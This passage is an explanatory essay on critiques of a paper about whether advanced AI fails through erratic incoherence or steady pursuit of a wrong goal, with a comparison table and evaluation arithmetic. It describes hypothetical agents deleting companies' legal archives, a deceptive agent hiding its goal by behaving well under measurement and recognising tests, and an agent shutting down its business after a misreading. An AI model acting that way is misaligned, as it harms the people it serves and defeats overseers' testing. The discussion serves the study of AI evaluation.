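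The result for reasoning length has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long chains of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than short ones can. The variety in answers would then come from the questions rather than the models. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

Critics also thought the paper overstated the effect of size, since coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. The researchers replied that incoherence rose with intelligence or size in two of their three main comparisons, the survey and the imitation task. In their revised post, they call the relationship "inconsistent", which is a fairer summary.

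The most disputed step is applying these test results to much more powerful systems. A small model that misses the lowest point of a surface lacks the ability to reach it, which is different from having the ability but aiming elsewhere. The researchers expect measured trends to predict the behaviour of advanced AI better than thought experiments do. They also say that an agent that deceived people in pursuit of a hidden goal would show up as biased, but this requires the agent to act on that goal while it is being measured. If it behaved well in tests, its bias would be small and its few errors might well look random. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about agents that now work for days.

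### What each kind of failure would look like

The two views predict different harms and call for different precautions:

| | Steady pursuit of a wrong goal | Erratic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies use the same agent to cut their bills | It deletes the legal archive at every company | It deletes an archive at one company and shuts down the website at another |
| Most likely harms | Those that take many coordinated steps | Those that take one irreversible step |
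| How to find it | Test situations where the wrong goal and the right one require different actions | Repeat the same test many times |
| How to reduce it | Clearer instructions and better training goals | Checks, backups and limits on irreversible actions |

In principle, one well-chosen test can reveal a consistent mistake, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. By contrast, evaluators need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens at random once in 1,000 runs. But to find a wrong goal, they have to think of a situation that would expose it, and an agent that recognises the test may behave differently.

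Erratic agents can also be powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggested multiplying an entity's total capability by the share it applies coherently. By this measure, a hypothetical agent with a capability of 10 that applies half of it coherently would be more effective than a perfectly coherent agent with a capability of 4. Humans are inconsistent, as one critic of the theory noted, but they have changed their environment more than any other animal.

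A single run can also combine both kinds of failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed its vending business because it had misread a delivery date. The misreading was erratic, since not every run began with it, but the agent's persistence then made the outcome worse.
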